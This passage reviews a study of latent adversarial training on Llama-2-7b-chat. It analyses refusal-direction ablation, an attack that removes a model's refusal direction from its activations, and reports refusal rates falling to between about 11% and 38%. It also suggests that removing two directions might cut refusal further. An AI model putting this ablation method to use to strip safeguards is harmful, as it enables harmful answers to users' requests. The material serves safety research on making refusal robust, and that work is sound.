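Examining a model's activations can help explain why it resists an attack, which behavioural tests can't do. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared activations in three variants of Llama-2-7b-chat: the original with its standard safety training, one trained further against an embedding adversary, and one given latent adversarial training (LAT) with an untargeted adversary at layer 4. They expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions in the activations, which would make it harder to remove.

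To test this, they paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that accounted for most of these differences. The top two directions accounted for 49.4% and 4.8% of the variance in the original model, 43.8% and 4.8% in the embedding-trained model, and about 54% and 20% in the LAT model. LAT had concentrated refusal rather than spreading it, with roughly three quarters of the variance in two directions.

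Abbas and colleagues then computed each model's refusal direction at layer 14 as the difference between average activations, and removed it at every layer and token position. They also removed directions taken from other model variants. The table shows how often each model still refused across 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
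|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding adversary | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to the removal of its own refusal direction. The evidence that it is more vulnerable than the original model is weak, because the two differ by 3.5 percentage points and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (16.9% to 23.9% for the original and 13.7% to 20.1% for LAT).

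The large difference from the embedding-trained model mostly reflects how well each direction works as an attack. The embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of the time after its own direction was removed, but only 13.7% after the LAT model's direction was removed instead. An attacker with both models could use the better direction. When all three models lose the same direction, the LAT model refuses at least as often as the others, though its lead over the embedding-trained model is within the noise. LAT seems to have made the refusal direction easier to find without making the model depend on it more.

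The LAT model's variance was concentrated in two directions, but Abbas and colleagues removed only one at a time. The second direction carried four times as much of the variance as the original model's second direction did, so removing both might lower the LAT model's refusal rate further.

These results bear on the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour instead of covering it up. Sheshadri and colleagues, who propose it, write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" it. If LAT had removed that circuitry, taking away refusal should leave a model that neither refuses nor gives useful harmful answers. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the LAT model stopped refusing 83% of the requests once its refusal direction was removed. It therefore seems more likely that the model had learned to refuse than that it had lost the ability to comply.

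Even so, the experiment doesn't settle the question, because it measured refusals, and some of the 83% may have been useless answers. It also tested untargeted LAT on one model, but the hypothesis is about the targeted version, which explicitly trains against harmful answers. For unlearning, the relearning tests are stronger evidence against the claim, since knowledge that returns after training on two documents can't have been erased.

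A more direct test would identify the parts of the original model that produce harmful answers and check whether they still work after LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues left that analysis to future work. A simpler test would remove refusal from both the original and the LAT model, then have experts compare the accuracy and completeness of their harmful answers. If the LAT model's harmful answers were much worse but its ordinary answers were as good as before, that would be evidence that LAT had removed the ability to produce harmful answers.
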